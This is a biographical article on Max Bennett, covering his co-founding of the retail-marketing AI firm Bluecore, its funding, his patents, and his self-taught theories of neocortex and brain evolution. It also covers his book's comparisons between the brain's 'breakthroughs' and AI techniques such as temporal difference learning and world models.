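# Max Bennett: Bluecore and Alby co-founder and independent researcher on brain evolution

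## Who is Max Bennett, and what did he do at Bluecore?

Max Bennett is an American technology entrepreneur who co-founded two companies that sell AI software to retailers, Bluecore and Alby. He is also an independent researcher, meaning that he works outside any university or institute, and he has published theories of how the brain evolved without any formal training in neuroscience. The main dates of his career are these:

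- Before 2013: he takes a degree in economics and mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis and works as a trader at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.
- 2013: he co-founds TriggerMail, a New York company that sends automatic emails on behalf of online shops. It takes the name Bluecore in early 2015.
- 2020 and 2021: he publishes single-author theory papers on the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and on brain evolution.
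- By April 2022: he has left his post as Bluecore's chief product officer.
- 2023: his book *A Brief History of Intelligence* comes out.
- November 2024: Bluecore buys Alby, the AI shopping-assistant company that Bennett had gone on to co-found and run, according to Sacra's *Bluecore acquires alby catalog AI*.
- May 2026: Insider One, a startup based in Istanbul, buys Bluecore, as reported in Bloomberg's *Insider One Buys Bluecore in AI Marketing Drive Ahead of IPO* (2026).

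### Education and the start of the company

Most of the detail about Bennett's education comes from his own biography page, *Meet Max*. He graduated summa cum laude and won the John M. Olin prize for the best honours thesis in economics. He gives no year for the degree or for his trading job at Goldman Sachs.

In an interview for Built In NYC's *How Bluecore uses AI to help retailers deliver marketing that doesn't annoy* (2018), Bennett said that Bluecore followed four years of work on several failed consumer products and grew out of a technical insight from one of them. He did not name the product or describe the insight. Balentine's *Trigger-Based Email Marketing* dates the company's establishment to March 2013. Xconomy's *TriggerMail Garners $118,000 Seed Financing* (2013) reports that by 5 April the company had $118,000 of seed money from Techstars, a programme that funds and advises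 very young companies.

Sources differ on who founded Bluecore. Wellfound, a startup jobs site, lists two founders, Fayez Mohamood and Mahmoud Arram. FinSMEs, reporting on an early funding round, named the same two as the company's leaders, Mohamood as chief executive and Arram as chief technology officer. However, a Built In NYC interview that included Arram introduced him and Bennett as Mohamood's co-founders, and a 2024 Bluecore press release calls Bennett an original co-founder. These two sources should outweigh a third-party profile, since one comes from the company and Arram took part in the other. Arram had known Mohamood since a freshman calculus class but met Bennett through Techstars, which may be why some lists name only two founders. The trade press of 2013 to 2015 quoted Mohamood and did not mention Bennett, so there is little public record of Bennett's work in the company's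 first two years.

### How a visit to a shop became an email

The product was triggered marketing, meaning messages sent automatically when a shopper does something, such as leaving a product in an online cart, or when a product changes in price or stock. Retailers could already buy software that did some of this, but it was hard to set up because a marketer had to connect the shop's website, product list and email system, and then define each trigger by hand. TriggerMail's selling point was that a retailer only had to paste a line of JavaScript code into its site.

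An early client, the women's fashion retailer BCBG Max Azria, described its use of the system to Digital Commerce 360 in early 2015. With a detail from VentureBeat's *Radically simple TriggerMail nabs $6M, changes name, imagines bigger* on how the software knew whom to write to, the sequence ran roughly as follows:

1. A shopper who has already given the shop her email address logs in and looks at a black, sparkly dress. The JavaScript on the page passes this to TriggerMail, along with her searches, the subcategories she opens and the price range she seems to prefer.
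2. TriggerMail matches the dress to its entry in the retailer's catalogue and picks out other products connected with it.
3. The shopper leaves the site without buying. Her departure is the trigger, and the retailer can have the email go out at once.
4. The software fills in an email template. It can show the dress itself, other black gowns, other sparkly dresses, or the shoes, earrings and handbag to go with them, as well as whatever is selling best.

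Beth Monda, BCBG's vice president of marketing for e-commerce, said that installation took two weeks and that customers opened these emails four times as often as typical ones. She declined to give more detail. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's effect, since someone who looked at a dress an hour ago is more likely than the average subscriber to open any message about it.

If the dress dropped in price or a similar one arrived, the system could also email the shoppers most likely to want it. That depended on knowing quickly when a catalogue had changed, and Bluecore later patented a way to detect this. Buckley, Arram and Guzzardo (2017), in *Directory update monitoring systems and methods*, describe collecting a stream of values from the devices of people visiting a website and passing on a new value only when the pattern indicates a true change. In effect, the system monitors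 the catalogue through ordinary shoppers' browsers. Bluecore called this a cornerstone of its technology when it announced the patent. Bennett is not among the inventors.

TriggerMail opened its platform in January 2014 with five retailers and ended the year with about 50. Mohamood told Digital Commerce 360 that clients typically paid between $1,000 and $30,000 a month, depending on their web traffic. The company renamed itself Bluecore to signal that its matching of shoppers to products could also work outside email, for instance in advertisements that follow a shopper to other sites.

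### When machine learning came in

Little in the BCBG example needed machine learning, in which software derives a rule from past data instead of following one that a person wrote. In 2013, TriggerMail said it offered ready-made email "recipes" for abandoned carts and lapsed customers. It also promised to determine the best email to send in real time, but didn't explain how. The reports of early 2015 are about triggers, templates and catalogue data.

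The change came over the next few years. Cooley's *Bluecore Raises Series D to Accelerate New AI Applications* (2020), an announcement by the law firm that advised on the deal, reports that Bluecore had built a fully automated email system over the previous four years, so the work began in about 2016. By February 2018 Bennett and Arram were both describing machine learning as part of the product. Arram spoke of models that kept learning from retail data. Bennett described a model that predicted what a customer would want, even among products the customer had never looked at. He said that his team had a working proof of concept within two months and that the 50 largest retailers in the world now used the model. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the same article's figure that Bluecore's technology reached 30 percent of the world's largest retailers.

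A later product, Smart Campaign, shows the difference. With ordinary email software, a marketer divides the mailing list into groups and writes a message for each. With Smart Campaign, according to Bluecore's *Smart Campaign* help page, the marketer sets up one campaign and machine learning chooses the best version for every subscriber, including people about whom the retailer has no data. Bluecore (2021) presented the whole platform as predictive AI built on linked data about who shoppers are, what they do, and what is in the catalogue.

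### Bennett's own part

In February 2018 Bennett was senior vice president of product and led two teams. Product management worked out what customers and the market needed and decided what to build, and product design was responsible for how the software looked and behaved. Arram was responsible for engineering and the overall architecture. In the interview, Bennett was concerned that marketers thought their campaigns were far more useful than recipients did. He expected that within five years retailers would be using AI to raise profits and growth, and thought that cluttered inboxes should then start to clear.

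His patents deal with the same problem. Patent Leaderboard's *Max Solomon Bennett* lists three US patents, all with several co-inventors: *Experience optimization* (granted in February 2022), *Automatic frequency capping* (March 2022) and *Smart campaign with autopilot features* (December 2023). Their titles correspond to features Bluecore sold for choosing what time of day to send an email, how often to email each person and what to put in the message.

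*Automatic frequency capping* (Knodel, Collet and colleagues, 2022) describes the second of these. A retailer that emails everyone daily will irritate some customers, but it will miss sales to others if it emails everyone monthly. Under the patented method, the retailer supplies a campaign's content and recipient list. The system trains a model on data about the recipients' past behavior, learns a suitable frequency for each one, and creates and sends the messages at that rate. Bluecore applied for the patent in June 2019, so the work behind it was done nearly three years before the grant. Bennett is one of six inventors. The patent is good evidence that he contributed to Bluecore's machine learning, but it does not separate his contribution from the others'.

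Bennett also appeared on Forbes's 30 Under 30, an annual list of young people in business and other fields. His own biography gives the year as 2016, while EXPLO, a summer programme he attended, gives it as 2017 and lists his category as enterprise technology.

### Funding and the billion-dollar valuation

Bluecore raised money from venture capital funds in several rounds, which are labeled by letter. Company announcements and press reports cover the first round and the largest. The amounts for the two middle rounds come from TexAu, a data aggregator, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The two sources agree on the amounts.

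| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Seed | $118,000 | Techstars |
| Early 2015 | Series A | $6 million | FirstMark Capital |
| December 2015 | Series B | $21 million | Georgian |
| October 2017 | Series C | $35 million | Norwest Venture Partners |
| June 2020 | Series D | $50 million | Georgian |
| August 2021 | Series E | $125 million | Georgian |

The 2021 round valued the company at $1 billion, according to Bluecore's announcement and VentureBeat's *Bluecore raises $125M to drive retail customer retention with big data*. Bluecore said it had raised more than $225 million in total by then. Sacra lists a Series F of $24.95 million in November 2024, the month of the Alby purchase.

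In 2013 Bluecore was a newly formed email company with $118,000 from an accelerator. It became a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion, eight years later. The Lavin Agency, which books Bennett as a speaker, conflates the two events when it says he founded "one of the very first AI unicorns in 2013". It also gives a revenue figure of $80 million without a date.

A much-repeated statistic about Bluecore's reach also comes from Bennett's own biographies. On *Meet Max*, he says that 25% of the top 100 retailers in the United States are customers. In a note for Retail Customer Experience's *Max Bennett*, he instead says 25% of the largest 100 brands, including Nike, Gap and CVS. Retailers and brands are different groups, and he does not identify the ranking behind either figure. VentureBeat's 2021 report independently names all three companies as clients, and Bluecore itself claimed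 more than 400 brands that year, so large retailers clearly used the product.

### Leaving, and a later return

At some point after the 2018 interview, Bennett became chief product officer, the title his biographies use. He had left the post by 20 April 2022, when Komlofske (2022) quoted Sherene Hilal as chief product officer in a sponsored article, *How Bluecore Is Making the Internet Less Spammy*. The exact date of his departure is not on record. The Lavin Agency says he "cashed out" and used the time to explore psychology, neuroscience and AI, which led to the book, but it gives no date or sum. The Daily Beast's short biography, *Max Bennett*, describes him as Alby's chief executive and Bluecore's former product chief.

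He seems to have returned to his job at Bluecore after the company bought Alby. In June 2025, *Max Bennett*, a speaker page for the retail conference eTail Palm Springs, listed him as Bluecore's chief product officer. The executive list on Bluecore's *Our Company* page gave him the same title in a copy stored in June 2026. That list must have been written after his first period in the job, because it names Kenny Teng as chief technology officer, a post that Arram still held in April 2022. By November 2026, six months after the sale to Insider One, Bluecore no longer included Bennett among its leaders.

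## How did he teach himself neuroscience and publish papers?

In December 2023, Bennett said in *BI 181 Max Bennett*, an episode of the neuroscience and AI podcast Brain Inspired, that he had become fascinated with neuroscience "over the last four years" and taught himself. He also emailed with neuroscientists, published his own papers and became loosely involved in some laboratories, which he did not name. He counted four researchers as mentors: Joseph LeDoux, known for work on fear and the amygdala; Karl Friston, a theorist of how brains predict their input; Eva Jablonka, who studies how learning evolved; and David Redish, who records from rats' brains while they make decisions. Bennett thought academics found him refreshing because he had no academic career to advance.

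The Lavin Agency says that he explored these subjects after he cashed out of Bluecore, but the dates make that doubtful. Four years before the interview is about the end of 2019, and the journal received his first paper, *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020), on 26 February 2020. The paper cites about 250 works, so he had probably been reading for some time by then. He had left Bluecore by April 2022, but no source puts his departure as early as 2019. The agency's order could still be right if he sold shares while he kept his job, but the simpler reading is that he began the research while he still worked there.

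He published two more papers in 2021: *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, which sets out 13 hypotheses, and *Five Breakthroughs*. He submitted them 16 days apart. Frontiers published all three papers in its journals under the label "Hypothesis and Theory", which covers new arguments and interpretations rather than new data.

| Paper | Journal | Submitted | Accepted | Reviewers |
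|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortical microcircuit | Frontiers in Neural Circuits | 26 February 2020 | 15 June 2020 | Conrado Bosman, Karl Friston |
| 13 hypotheses | Frontiers in Psychology | 25 March 2021 | 16 June 2021 | Annemie Ploeger, Kurt Kotrschal |
| Five breakthroughs | Frontiers in Neuroanatomy | 10 April 2021 | 13 July 2021 | Hans Hofmann, Jon Arellano |

Friston reviewed the first paper and was a mentor to Bennett by 2023, but it is unclear whether they knew each other at the time of the review. Reviewers of a theory paper can judge whether the argument is coherent and treats the literature fairly, but they have no new experiment to check. By March 2026, four and a half years after publication, the journal's page for *Five Breakthroughs* listed about 20,300 views but only 12 citations, which is few for a model of the whole history of the human brain.

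### One circuit for the whole neocortex

The neocortex handles vision, hearing, planning and much else, yet its wiring looks similar throughout. Many of its connections run within columns 300 to 600 microns wide, and a human brain may have more than a million of these columns. Some researchers infer that every column performs the same computation, and that areas differ only in which signals they receive and where they send their output.

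Bennett gives two main reasons to take this idea seriously. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex, that area began to work like visual cortex. The human neocortex also almost tripled in size over the last three million years, which is probably too little time for new circuitry to evolve but enough for an old circuit to multiply. He limits his theory to sensory cortex because the frontal areas depart most from the common pattern.

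He built on hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a theory of the neocortex by Jeff Hawkins, another technology entrepreneur who turned to brain research. In HTM, a neuron can be inactive, active or "predictive", meaning partly charged but not yet firing. If a column has learned that B follows A, the arrival of A makes some of the neurons for B predictive. If B comes next, those neurons fire first and silence their neighbors, so the column represents "B after A" with different neurons from "B after Z". A chain of these steps can represent a whole sequence.

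The difficulty is timing. On the account Bennett uses, a connection strengthens quickly only if two neurons fire within about a tenth of a second of each other. But a person can hear "A", wait five seconds, hear "B", wait again, hear "C" and then repeat all three. Bennett's main addition to HTM is a way to bridge the gaps:

1. A arrives. The frontal cortex and the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, send the column a fixed code for the episode, and the column links this code to A.
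2. During the pause they send the same code about five times a second. Each time, the column replays A although the person hears nothing.
3. B arrives. The latest replay of A ended only about 10 milliseconds earlier, so the connection between them can strengthen. From then on the code sets off A and then B.
4. C joins the sequence in the same way. After enough replays, the column puts out its code for the whole of ABC as soon as it receives A.

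Replay would interfere with incoming sounds if both happened at once. Bennett therefore proposes that columns alternate between receiving input and sending results, and that the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the neocortex, synchronizes them. Each state lasts about 50 milliseconds when a person is at rest and about 100 when the person is paying attention.

Attention works by biasing a competition between interpretations. Signals from the frontal cortex can help someone see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, but not as a unicorn, because nothing in the drawing supports one.

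Bennett also uses the theory to explain why people can hold only about seven items in working memory. A 100-millisecond output state has room for about seven cycles of a fast brain rhythm called gamma, with one item replayed in each cycle. Lisman and Idiart had already noticed this ratio. Bennett suggests that a longer output state would hold more items but slow the processing of new input, and that evolution produced a compromise.

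Psychologists had known the number seven for decades, so this is an explanation after the fact, like much of the paper's support. Anatomists could still test the theory by checking for several connections that Bennett marks in his wiring diagrams as hypothesized but unverified. He also expects attention to strengthen the brain's theta rhythm, which is slower than gamma, but he acknowledges studies that found a weaker one. He suggests that strenuous attention might lengthen the input state to 150 milliseconds and shorten the output state to 50, which would look like weaker theta in the standard analysis. If the theory fits both a rise and a fall, measurements of theta power can't do much to test it.

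A reader on the discussion forum of Hawkins's company, Numenta, raised the more basic objection that Bennett's scheme moves the hard part of the problem into the hippocampus, which must somehow "know" when to hold a code steady and when to change it. The reader also argued that a single hippocampus would be a bottleneck for the many regions of the neocortex that work in parallel. The first point is strong, because Bennett's worked example takes the steady episode code as given.

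Work in the tradition of HTM has since put less weight on hierarchy. In Bennett's version, low-level columns recognize fragments and a higher column combines them. For example, a column that receives only the treble notes can't distinguish two songs that start on the same note, but a column above it also receives the bass and can tell them apart. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (2025) instead treats every column as its own learning system that combines input over several movements of a sensor. It proposes that two regions can work in parallel and in a hierarchy at the same time.

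### From product releases to brain evolution

Bennett wrote his next two papers about evolution rather than circuits. On Brain Inspired he connected this approach with his work in technology, where people often make sense of a complicated thing by starting with a simple version and following the changes in order. One of his examples was Tesla's move from an expensive Roadster to the Model S and then the Model 3. He called the habit a "cognitive bias" that he had brought with him. It also led him to ask what animals could newly do once they had a neocortex, instead of what the neocortex does.

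The best-known account of the brain evolving in stages was Paul MacLean's triune brain, which consisted of a reptilian core for instincts, a layer from early mammals for emotions, and a layer from later mammals for reasoning. Biologists have largely rejected it, partly because lizards also have structures related to the supposed emotional layer. Bennett also objected on engineering grounds that instincts, emotions and reasoning do not correspond to particular algorithms, so MacLean's scheme does little to help explain how the brain works.

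To build a replacement, he needed a way to date abilities that leave almost no fossil record. In the 13-hypotheses paper, Bennett sets three conditions for claiming that an ability emerged in the early members of some group of animals:

- **In-group condition:** varied, early-branching members of the group have the ability, and it depends on neural machinery that they share by descent.
- **Out-group condition:** animals that branched off earlier lack the ability, or they achieve it with unrelated machinery, or the simplest family tree has the group's early members adapting an older structure to the new use.
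- **Stem-group condition:** the ability would have helped the group's earliest, now extinct members in the surroundings where they lived.

His first hypothesis is that steering toward good things and away from bad ones, for instance by smell, began with the first bilaterians roughly 600 million years ago. Bilaterians are animals whose left and right sides mirror each other.

The in-group evidence includes an experiment on the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers put a line of copper, which the worm avoids, across the middle of a dish and a food smell on the far side. Whether the worm crosses depends on how strong the smell is relative to the copper and, as Bennett added on the podcast, on how hungry the worm is. Neurons that respond to food excite cells that drive the worm forward, while neurons that respond to copper excite cells that make it turn. These two sets of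 cells inhibit each other, so the stronger signal usually determines whether the worm moves forward or turns. Flatworms make a similar trade-off. If a light shines where the food is, they stop farther from the food when the light is brighter.

Bennett uses sea anemones and jellyfish as the out-group, since their ancestors split off before the first bilaterians. An anemone waits for food to come within reach, and jellyfish generally do not swim toward prey. Exceptions include box jellyfish, which can steer around obstacles, and hydras (small relatives of the anemones), which move toward light. Bennett discounts box jellyfish because their eyes evolved independently, but he gives no comparable reason for setting hydras aside.

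The stem-group evidence comes from fossils of small, worm-like animals that moved over mats of microbes on the seabed, where following a chemical trail would have led to food.

Single-celled organisms also steer, so Bennett claims only that bilaterians were the first to do it with neurons and muscles. The copper experiment is good evidence that a tiny brain can weigh two signals against each other, but it cannot show when that ability arose. Dating it depends on comparing bilaterians with anemones and jellyfish, and the rules for that comparison are loose, since a case that doesn't fit can be counted as having evolved separately. In slides for a later talk, Bennett (2024) tightened the rules somewhat by leaving out the third way of meeting the out-group condition.

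### The five breakthroughs

*Five Breakthroughs* groups the abilities into a few large steps. Bennett explains the idea with an analogy in which an alien watches a nineteenth-century home convert from gas to electricity. Cables, switches and circuit boards appear, and the owners start to read at night, heat rooms without a fire and telephone their relatives. The alien can't work out the value of a single switch or find a single part responsible for reading at night, because the same wiring serves all the new activities. It would need to know about electricity to make sense of the changes.

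The equivalent in a brain is a breakthrough, one new capability that many physical changes made possible and that animals then used in many ways. The order also matters, because each breakthrough had to work with the brain that came before it, just as television sets had to run on the voltage that homes already had.

| Breakthrough | Animals | Main brain changes | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early bilaterians | The first brain; sensory neurons that sort things into good and bad | Finding food, escaping danger |
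| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Pallium (the forerunner of the neocortex), basal ganglia, tectum, cerebellum | Navigating by a mental map, timing, learning when an expected event fails to happen |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Neocortex | Planning routes, remembering episodes, learning from choices not taken |
| Mentalizing | Early primates | Granular prefrontal cortex and new sensory association areas | Understanding other minds, learning skills by watching, anticipating future needs |
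| Speaking | Early humans | Changed connections between frontal and rear language areas | Language and music |

Much of this is synthesis, and Bennett credits his predecessors. Paul Cisek had argued that complex behavior develops by refining older behavior, Simona Ginsburg and Jablonka had traced the evolution of learning, and Elisabeth Murray and her co-authors had traced that of memory. Bennett wanted to cover the whole span from the first bilaterians to humans, pair brain changes with new abilities, and show how each step depended on earlier ones.

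The difference between reinforcing and simulating comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward. With model-free learning, an animal learns which action pays off in each situation. With model-based learning, it plays out possible actions in an internal model before it chooses. Bennett argues that early vertebrates had only model-free learning, and that the neocortex gave early mammals the model-based kind. He proposes the following sequence for a rat that reaches a fork in a maze and is unsure where to go:

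1. Columns in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area that builds a model of the animal's intentions, make conflicting predictions. The conflict stops the rat.
2. The hippocampus runs through possible paths, and the sensory cortex produces the sights and smells that would go with them.
3. The basal ganglia, which learn what leads to reward, respond to an imagined path as they would to a real one. When a path triggers enough dopamine, the rat moves.

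Redish's recordings support part of this. Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire at particular places, and while the rat pauses at the fork and looks back and forth, they fire in sequence for each route ahead. In another of his experiments, rats moved around a circuit of feeding spots, where a sound indicated how long they would have to wait for food. Some rats turned down a wait of about 3 seconds in the hope of a better food at the next spot, but the wait there was 45 seconds. They paused, their brains reactivated the pattern for the choice they had passed up, and on the next round they were more likely to accept the short wait. The detailed circuit that Bennett proposes based on such findings remains a hypothesis.

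He returned to the idea of a repeated column to explain mentalizing. If all columns perform the same computation, a new area can add a new ability only through its connections. The granular prefrontal cortex, which Bennett says is unique to primates, receives input from the anterior cingulate. He infers that it models the animal's own intentions, and that such a model also works for other animals' minds or its own future mind.

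In one study he relies on, rats and squirrel monkeys chose between a large and a small portion of thirst-inducing food, such as dates or raisins. Those that took the large portion had to wait much longer for water. The monkeys learned to choose the small portion, but the rats did not. Bennett said on the podcast that researchers had questioned this study, and he thought one attempt to repeat it had found a weaker effect.

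Speaking is the least developed of the five. Bennett attributes language and music to changes in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibers, but makes no claim about exactly how the brain produces language. He compares the circuit to long short-term memory networks, which he calls the most popular language models, though a newer design, the transformer, had largely replaced them by 2021.

### Birds, fish and first approximations

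Birds have no neocortex, yet some seem to have abilities that Bennett's model associates with it. He cites evidence that pigeons can answer an unexpected question about their own recent past, which is his test for episodic memory, and some evidence that birds understand other minds. He replies that the model describes only the human lineage, so an ability that emerged in early mammals could also have evolved separately in birds.

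Anatomy gives him some support. The region of a bird's brain that researchers compare with the neocortex consists of clusters of neurons, whereas the neocortex has six layers and a turtle's cortex has three. Bennett concludes that birds and mammals each rebuilt a simpler three-layered structure differently. He also suggests that simulation may require fast, energy-intensive processing that only warm-blooded animals could sustain, which would fit both groups.

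This reply preserves the timeline but weakens the link between simulation and the structure of the neocortex. If birds can simulate with clusters of neurons, simulation doesn't require a six-layered neocortex, and only evidence from mammals can support the claim that the neocortex made simulation possible in mammals.

Fish are a bigger problem for the model, because if fish and mammals both plan, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor did too, long before the neocortex existed. Fish can find a new route to a goal even when they must first lose sight of it. Bennett does not count this as planning, because a fish could learn which place to head for next without imagining the journey. He said on Brain Inspired that place-like neurons in fish seem to represent only where the animal is, never where it might go.

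He also volunteered a counterexample from a study that nobody had repeated, in which a fish learned about its surroundings without a reward and used the knowledge later, an ability called latent learning. Bennett acknowledged that this species might have evolved model-based learning independently, or that his basic idea might be wrong and the ability might go back to early fish. Similar results from several distantly related fish would make the second explanation much more likely.

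Some of the evidence for the timetable is a lack of reports. Bennett writes that he knows of no study showing that non-mammals mentally play out options at a choice point or learn from choices they did not make. He acknowledges that researchers publish fewer negative results than positive ones and rarely give distantly related species the same tests. The lack of reports may therefore be due as much to gaps in the research as to limits in the animals' abilities.

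More generally, he defends the model as a first approximation. He calls it a model rather than a theory, and accepts that it leaves out many changes so that it can explain the important ones simply. On the podcast he said it would be ridiculous to claim that brains did not change between the first vertebrates and the first mammals, but that he was surprised by how little they had changed. This is a reasonable defense of a summary, but it does not settle how many exceptions the summary can have before it misleads. In 2021 he described MacLean's triune brain as "completely wrong", but two years later he thought its critics had been partly unfair, since MacLean had also meant it as a first approximation.

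## What does his book say about AI, and how was it received?

Mariner Books, an imprint of HarperCollins, published *A Brief History of Intelligence* in October 2023. In it, Bennett describes the five breakthroughs for general readers and compares each one with work in AI, which his papers mostly mentioned in passing.

The idea came out of his business career. In *Exploring the History of Intelligence*, a 2024 podcast episode from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, Bennett said he kept running into Moravec's paradox when he applied machine learning. The paradox, named after the computer scientist Hans Moravec, is that computers easily do things people find hard, such as fast arithmetic, but struggle with things people find effortless, such as washing dishes. He bought a neuroscience textbook to read over a summer, expecting it to explain how the brain works. It didn't, so he kept reading.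 Neuroscientists ignored his emails, and he submitted his first paper to a journal partly so that someone would have to tell him why the idea was bad. Friston, one of the reviewers, liked it and then became an informal mentor, so their relationship seems to have begun with the review.

Bennett has given two accounts of how his papers relate to his book. In a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett*, he said that his papers snowballed into an idea for a book and that he took a year off to write it. He told Lux Capital that he first put the book's core ideas into two papers so that they would be peer reviewed. Both accounts can be true if the 2020 paper led to the book and the two 2021 papers tested its argument. He had considered graduate school, but his business commitments were too great. He also thought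 that an outsider would be most useful as a link between academics and the public.

Bennett deliberately left a definition of intelligence out of the book. He told The Cognitive Revolution that leading researchers define it differently but go on to study much the same things. He uses AI to check theories of the brain. A description of how animals learn may sound convincing, but a machine programmed to follow it may fail to learn.

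### Reinforcing: learning from changed expectations

Bennett's best example of this check begins with the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who put cats in cages that opened when the cat pulled a latch or did something else he had chosen. The cats' escape times fell gradually, although Thorndike had expected a cat that had solved the puzzle once to escape immediately the next time. He concluded that animals try things more or less at random and become more likely to repeat whatever came just before a success. Fish finding their way through gaps in a tank also improve gradually.

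In the 1950s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky built SNARC, a machine that applied Thorndike's rule to a maze. Bennett says it failed because the actions that earn a reward often come long before the reward. In chess, for example, the move that wins a game may come 20 turns before checkmate. A learner that strengthens only its last few moves will miss that move, and one that strengthens every move will also reward its blunders and need a huge number of games.

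The computer scientist Richard Sutton found a way around this, called temporal difference learning. One part of the system chooses actions, and another continually predicts how much reward to expect from the current position. After each step the system calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards expected from the old and new positions, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program's move raises its estimated chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. If γ is 1, the error is +0.2, and the program becomes more likely to make that move in similar positions, even though the game is far from over. If a move lowers the estimate, the error is negative and the program becomes less likely to make that move. TD-Gammon, a program that learned to play backgammon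 well, was an early practical success.

The same formula fits a finding that had puzzled neuroscientists. Once a monkey has learned that a signal comes before a treat, its dopamine neurons fire in a burst at the signal rather than at the treat, where the burst would come if dopamine simply registered rewards. In temporal difference learning, the signal raises the expected reward, which produces a positive error. The treat only confirms what the monkey expected, so the error is about zero.

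Bennett argues that early vertebrates already learned this way, because the basal ganglia of fish work much like those of mammals. But in 2024 he knew of no direct recordings from fish dopamine neurons, only recordings from nearby structures that seemed to carry similar error signals. The evidence that monkeys and mice use the algorithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when it evolved.

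Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, questioned the order of the breakthroughs, asking why a worm wouldn't benefit from a sophisticated image detector that could recognize a predator, even without reinforcement learning. Bennett replied that simple worms can link two events only if they happen within about two seconds of each other. A worm with such a detector could recognize many more things but would have little ability to learn what to do about them, so the detector might not be useful enough to justify the energy it used. He also acknowledged that such a detector may not have been able to evolve in so small a brain.

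Bennett doesn't think reward explains everything people do. In *What is Intelligence?*, he told the podcast host Andrea Hiott about an experiment in which people had to read words aloud before joining a group. Those who read embarrassing words later said they liked the group more than those who read innocuous ones. A simple reward learner should like the group less, because joining was more unpleasant. Drawing on Friston's work, Bennett argues that the frontal cortex builds a model of the person's own behavior, and that people infer from this model that they must like a group if they went through so much to join it.

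### Simulating: planning in an internal model

For the third breakthrough, Bennett compares the neocortex to a generative model, an AI system that learns by predicting its own input and comparing the prediction with what arrives. Once trained, it can also produce predictions without input. He thinks the neocortex checks its predictions against the senses in ordinary perception and generates them without sensory input when an animal plans.

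Researchers have usually emphasized the first use, but Bennett thinks the second better explains why the neocortex evolved. Fish have no neocortex, yet experimenters have trained them to squirt water at a picture of a particular human face, and the fish still choose that face when it is shown from a new angle. Damage to the motor cortex has surprisingly mild effects in some mammals. Rats with this damage can still walk and perform skills they know well, but they have trouble learning new ones, and cats with it get worse at planning their steps across small platforms. Bennett infers that the motor cortex originally planned movements and began to control them more directly only later, in primates.

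Bennett also gives the example of a monkey that plays rock, paper, scissors. If it plays rock and loses to paper, it becomes more likely to play scissors next. Trial and error alone would teach it only to avoid rock, so it should choose paper and scissors equally often. Bennett concludes that the monkey imagined the move that would have won. But a simpler rule, to play whatever beats the opponent's last move, would produce the same result, so this is weaker evidence than Redish's recordings of rats at a fork in a maze.

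The best-known AI counterpart is AlphaZero, a program that plays out possible moves in Go or chess before choosing one. Bennett wrote in *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, a summary from the time of the book's release, that such systems still could not plan reliably outside the simplified conditions of a board game. A squirrel running from tree to tree, by contrast, has noisy information, changing needs and unlimited places to put each paw.

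On The Cognitive Revolution, he said machines might still need new ideas about when to stop and think, how to narrow an enormous number of possible futures to a few, and how to judge the imagined outcomes. He could picture a chain of language models doing all of this, and expected people would soon find out how well it worked. By late 2026, agents built on language models could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks require them to choose an approach, anticipate its effects and change course when it fails, so his claim about planning no longer holds for work on a computer. It may still hold for the physical tasks he had in mind, such as balancing on a branch or handling wet plates, which writing software does not involve.

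### What he thought language models lacked

In the book, Bennett wrote that AI at the time had the early breakthroughs, steering and reinforcing, and the latest one, language, but had skipped the two in between. It had no world model, AI researchers' name for the kind of internal model that mammals use to plan. It also lacked the mentalizing of primates.

He had softened this view by the time he spoke to Lux Capital in 2024. He still thought that language models lacked both abilities, but said that scale might make up for this in many practical uses. A language model can be trained on millions of word problems about what other people know and believe, far more than a child could read, and may then perform so well that the difference is hard to detect. He was more worried about unfamiliar situations. He feared that a robot using a language model to help elderly people at home would make serious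 mistakes about what they meant.

This is a considerable change. If scale can substitute for a world model in practice, the brain offers one possible route to capable AI but may not be needed. Bennett made much the same point when he argued for "diverse investments". He thought larger models might be enough, but also that people might look back in five years on a "hype cycle" and still have no robots to do the dishes. In December 2023, on Brain Inspired, he had been confident that human-like AI would arrive within a decade. In 2024 he also doubted there would ever be a single artificial general intelligence, and expected systems specialized for different kinds of work.

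His main technical concern in 2024 was continual learning. A person can learn a new fact without losing old ones, but a neural network that trains on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bennett saw a version of this in his own experiments when models he trained further on small datasets fitted the new examples too closely and got worse at other tasks. A network in training will also start to learn nonsense such as "one plus one equals four", which a person would try to fit into what they already know and reject if they couldn't.

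He suggested that brains may protect old knowledge by changing connections mainly when something unexpected happens, and by replaying memories, perhaps during sleep. He did not expect such a mechanism to replace backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections, but thought it might control when the adjustments happen. Other researchers were attaching separate memory stores to language models. He told Hiott that this might come to feel like continual learning without actually being it. He also said he was spending more of his own time on new learning algorithms.

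Bennett also complained that language models do not test hypotheses. He told Lux Capital that ChatGPT would believe the world was flat if its training data said so, and that people had to keep falsehoods out of the data by hand. He distinguished hypothesis testing from the kind of curiosity AI researchers already knew how to produce. DeepMind had trained a program to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by rewarding it whenever it failed to predict the next frame. The reward made the program seek out new rooms, but did not make it detect contradictions in its knowledge and try to resolve them.

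This view also needs updating. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had not, and coding agents routinely ran their own programs and revised them when a test failed. These systems can find and correct errors that nobody removed from their data. But they do this during a task, and how a model should permanently revise what it has learned is still an open question.

### Machines that infer what people want

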